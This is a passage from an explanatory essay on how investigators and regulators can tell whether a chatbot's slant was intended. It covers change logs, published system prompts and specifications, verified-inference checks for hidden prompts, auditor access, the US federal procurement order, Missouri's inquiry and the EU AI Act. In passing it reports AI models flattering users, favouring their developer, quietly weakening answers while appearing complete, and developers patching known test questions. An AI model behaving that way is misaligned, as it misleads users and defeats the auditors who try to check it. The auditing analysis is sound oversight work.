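OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged the flattery that GPT-4o developed. Outsiders can learn from such documents what a company says it wanted, which they can't learn from the model's answers, however many they collect. Some of these documents are public, but outsiders usually see the rest only after a leak, a lawsuit or a regulator's demand.

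### From a change log to a motive

Suppose an investigator gets the kettle retailer's files. Saved answers already show that Norvane's share of recommendations rose from 30% in March to 60% in April. The change log for the system prompt shows that a merchandising manager added "prefer Norvane" on April 1. This links the rise to a change in the prompt on a specific date, though proving that the line caused the rise still requires running the assistant without it. The log also shows that someone with permission to edit the prompt chose to favour the brand.

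A contract signed on March 28 gives the retailer a commission on Norvane sales. The retailer therefore had a motive, but the manager may never have seen the contract. A March 31 message from the manager, "Norvane deal starts tomorrow, get them to the top", would remove most of that doubt.

Messages written at the time are usually better evidence of purpose than later testimony, because the writer didn't yet know that anyone would complain. A witness can explain what an ambiguous message meant and who agreed to it. But witnesses forget things and protect themselves, and in a large company each may know only one part of the system. An engineer could honestly testify that nobody discussed kettles, even though a colleague in sales discussed them often.

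Training records help most when the preference is in the weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues argue that datasets and training details can help trace a risk to an intentional choice, and that internal test reports show how the developer responded to what it found. If staff measured the preference before launch and released the model anyway, they at least accepted it. Records can also suggest that a preference was accidental. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that found hateful and child-abuse material earlier users had overlooked.

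### Sorting behaviour with a specification

Published system prompts are the most specific public documents. xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub in May 2025, after the replies about South Africa. Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, although Neowin (2025) called xAI's release a first for a leading AI company.

Specifications describe how a developer wants its models to behave in general, including in situations that no prompt mentions. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. An outsider can use these documents to judge whether the company intended a behaviour, tolerates it, or has a policy against it.

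| Behaviour | What the developer has published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude keeps its opinion on abortion to itself | Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues | Intended |
| A shop's assistant, built on Claude, discusses only the shop's products | Businesses may restrict Claude's tasks, but may not turn it against users | Tolerated |
| Claude goes easier on Anthropic than on other companies | Beyond the harm Claude's own conduct could do to Anthropic, the company's interests get no special weight in its advice | Contrary to policy |
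| GPT-4o flatters its users | OpenAI's rules discourage flattery | Contrary to policy |
| ChatGPT keeps mentioning goblins | Nothing about goblins | Unclear |

The third row is relevant to Finke and Casper's finding that Claude treated Anthropic's controversies more favourably than other companies'. If the constitution reflects what Anthropic wants, that favouritism is a failure of training rather than a goal. The constitution is therefore some evidence against deliberate steering, but a company that wanted a loyal chatbot would be unlikely to say so publicly.

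Anthropic has also departed from its January constitution, under which Claude is not to give a watered-down answer while pretending otherwise. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with the safeguard that quietly weakened some answers about AI development. Anyone who noticed those answers and checked them against the constitution would have mistaken a deliberate design for a fault.

As specifications become more general, they also clearly classify fewer behaviours as compliant or non-compliant. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) that it retired much of the detailed style guidance because more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.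 This may well produce better models, but an outsider can much more easily show that a chatbot broke a specific rule than that it showed too little care.

### Is the published prompt the one that runs?

A published prompt is good evidence of what a company told its model only if the model receives that text and nothing else. In July 2025, people blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a line in the published prompt, while xAI blamed old instructions that a code update had brought back. Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic's published prompts left out the long instructions for tools such as web search.

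If the developer also sells the model through an API, an outsider can test whether the published prompt matches the one the consumer app uses. The tester gives the API model the published prompt, sends the same questions to the app, and runs an equality test on the two sets of answers. If the test finds a difference, the cause could be a hidden instruction, web search, memory or a different version of the model. If it finds none, the app could still have a hidden instruction that applies only under a condition none of the questions met.

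Verified inference is a much stricter test. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, start from the fact that a model's random choices aren't really random to anyone who knows the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Many systems choose each token by adding noise to the scores and taking the highest total:

total_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i

Here ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and g_i is the noise, which the seed fixes. A checker with a trusted copy of the model, the same prompt and the same seed can therefore work out which token an honest provider should have produced.

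Suppose the next word is the name of a kettle brand, and T is 1. Under the published prompt, Norvane has a score of 1.5 and noise of 0.9, for a total of 2.4. The rival brand Calder has a score of 2.0 and noise of 1.2, for a total of 3.2, so the checker predicts "Calder". If the provider has secretly added a line that raises Norvane's score by 1, Norvane's total is 3.4 and the assistant writes "Norvane". The checker records a gap of 0.8, which is Calder's total minus Norvane's under the published prompt.

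One gap proves little, because small differences in arithmetic between machines can also change a token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the same input, run 1,000 times without random sampling, gave 80 different outputs. The checker therefore averages over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched between an honest provider and the checker. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated a model stored at 4-bit precision from the original (AUC above 0.999). Smaller changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different hardware.

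The tests didn't cover hidden system prompts, but a hidden line that changes the scores should show up in the same way. The provider must not be able to pick the seed after seeing the result, or it could try seeds until an honest run happened to recommend Norvane.

The larger obstacle is that the checker needs the weights. Anyone can run a simple version of the check on a downloadable model today if they can set the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a seed. Only the developer or an inspector it admits can run the check on a closed model. In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that the computation was correct without revealing the weights. But one system that Karvonen and colleagues describe took about 44 minutes to produce a proof for each token of a 7-billion-parameter model.

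Neither an output comparison nor verified inference can show how a model got its weights. The copy that has "prefer Norvane" trained into it would pass a perfect check with an empty prompt, because the stated model did run with the stated prompt. To find out whether somebody put the preference there, an investigator has to look at the training.

### The argument over auditors' access

Casper and colleagues argue more broadly that auditors need to do more than send a model inputs and read its outputs. There are too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their results reflect those guesses. They also can't test an output filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

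One of their examples concerns a chatbot that panders to users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can only look for pandering in its answers to users who say they are liberal or conservative. An auditor who can read the model's internal activity could check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If no classifier could tell from that activity which side the user had named, the auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics.

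Developers worry that such access would leak their weights and trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries handle the same problem. Auditors could run tests on the developer's servers through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules.

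Google took the other side in 2021, when it lobbied the EU over the draft AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but outside testing does have advantages. It is cheap, it examines the product that people actually use, and rival groups can repeat it. Outside testers also don't need anyone's permission, so they have less reason to avoid annoying a company than auditors who depend on it for access.

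The AuditBench results also weaken the case for tools that read a model's internals. Documents and data are probably more useful than weights for questions about intent. Weights can show that a model favours a brand, but they don't record whether someone asked for that, as an email might.

Access in 2026 depends mostly on who is asking. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from developers and request access to the models, including source code. The Digital Services Act also lets researchers request some data about ChatGPT. In the United States, federal agencies can ask for extensive documentation before they buy a model, but most journalists, academics and customers still have only the outputs.

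### The US order against intentional partisanship

The paperwork that American agencies ask for comes from a rule about intent. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order published in the Federal Register that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, limits which language models federal agencies may buy but doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else. Models must be truthful and neutral, and developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the models' outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

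The word "intentionally" excludes a lean that a model picked up from web text, or from training that only rewarded true statements, as in Fulay and colleagues' experiment, because nobody encoded that lean on purpose. An agency could measure the lean with a thousand paired prompts and still have no proof that the developer broke this part of the rule. It might have a better case under the order's requirement that models be neutral, although that requirement describes tools that don't "manipulate" responses, which may also imply intent.

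The exception makes disclosure matter as much as intent. The order lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Read literally, the order would allow a vendor to sell a partisan chatbot whose prompt any user can read, but forbid a much milder slant that the vendor added secretly.

The order itself contains an inference from outputs to intent. It describes an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings because it was "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". This closely matches the Gemini case, in which Google decided to show a range of people but, by its own account, did not decide to accept less accuracy in return.

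In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), who directs the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. Every vendor of a language model has to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users, and a way for users to report biased outputs. Large developers publish most of this anyway, and very little of it bears on intent.

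The useful evidence is in a longer list that agencies may request if they think they need it. It includes:

- system prompts, and training steps that affect how factual the answers are
- the kinds of output that filters block
- changes made to comply with another government's regulations
- results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired political prompts
- prompts, filters or fine-tuning that a reseller added

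The item on foreign regulations could help explain why Chinese models refuse political requests, since outsiders struggle to tell legal compliance from general caution. But a reseller can disclose only what the developer is willing to share, and Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

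### The rule in late 2026

The order and the guidance remain in force. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on including the principles in its contracts. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on October 20 the Pentagon sent its buyers templates for requesting documents and writing contracts, and reminded them that compliance is mandatory. The budget office exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where they can.

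The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has moved its AI contract clause away from intent. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes drafts from March and June. The final version dropped the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The clause took effect on October 19, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, and formal rulemaking is still to follow.

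This rule is easier to apply because an agency that finds bias in its own tests no longer has to prove that anyone intended it. A careless vendor can break the rule without meaning to favour anyone, and a vendor with good records of its training and testing can defend itself even if some bias remains. The government may also run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Contractors must report any change that materially increases bias within seven days.

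### Missouri's inference from a ranking

In July 2025, Missouri drew a conclusion about intent from a very small sample. The sample came from MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that had asked six chatbots on June 23 to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last, Grok and DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer.

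Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta on July 9. His office announced in *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* that the companies would have to explain why their AI "appears to deliberately down rank" leaders like Trump. Bailey suspected they had broken the state's consumer protection law by advertising biased products as neutral.

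The letter to Microsoft wrongly names Copilot as one of three chatbots that put Trump last (Bailey, 2025). The MRC article it cites reports that Copilot gave no ranking. Missouri was therefore asking Microsoft for records of a decision behind an answer that Copilot hadn't given in the test.

The evidence against each of the other companies is one reported answer to one question. If five chatbots ordered the presidents at random, at least three would put Trump last about 6% of the time. That makes pure chance a little unlikely, but chatbots learn from overlapping text and don't answer at random. Trump's record on this subject attracts both strong praise and strong criticism, so it isn't surprising that he came first or last in every ranking. There is also no agreed correct order to measure the answers against. The ranking depends on how much weight one gives to moving an embassy, to remarks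 about a rally or to the number of antisemitic incidents, though Bailey treats it as a matter of historical fact.

Web search is another possible cause. All three chatbots that put Trump last were among those that, according to MRC, supplement their answers with search results. MRC doesn't list Grok among them, and it didn't use DeepSeek's search function. Five rankings are too few to separate the effect of search from the effect of the company. Meta AI ranked Biden first even though it wrote that its search results contained no direct information on his stance, which looks more like a weak answer than a policy.

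Missouri could have learned much more by repeating the question with search on and off, rewording it, and asking for rankings on other subjects. Even a consistent tilt against Trump would not have revealed its cause. The Oversight Board had far more data on chatbots' political refusals and still said it could not determine the causes, PBS reported.

In his letters, Bailey asked for records of any policy to treat people differently by political affiliation, and for documents on the training data and design behind the ranking. Such records could settle the question, but the law might not let a state demand them on these grounds. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar quoted in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, argues that Missouri can't use the threat of a consumer investigation to change how companies' products speak about the president. She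 bases this on *NRA v. Vullo*, a unanimous 2024 Supreme Court ruling against a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to cut ties with the NRA.

Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School warned that the demands might turn up emails in which employees criticise conservatives. Such an email would be embarrassing, but it would be weak evidence about the model, because an investigator would need to know whether the writer helped train it and whether anything changed as a result.

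### The EU's test of objective or effect

European law avoids part of this difficulty. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. The distortion must seriously impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

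The word "or" means that a regulator can rely on effect alone. An experiment can measure effect without anyone reading a company's email, as Herdağdelen and colleagues did when they used coin flips to measure the coding agent's lean. The Act's preamble adds that a provider need not have intended the significant harm.

The ban is still narrow. That coding agent gave honest arguments for defensible options, so it probably wouldn't count as manipulative or deceptive. Overpaying for a Norvane kettle is hardly significant harm, although a patient steered towards the wrong drug might suffer it.

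Intent still matters under the EU AI Act. Its ban on manipulation covers only subliminal techniques and those that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", so a company accused of the second kind can argue that nobody planned its chatbot's habit. When setting a fine, which can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the regulator must also consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently.
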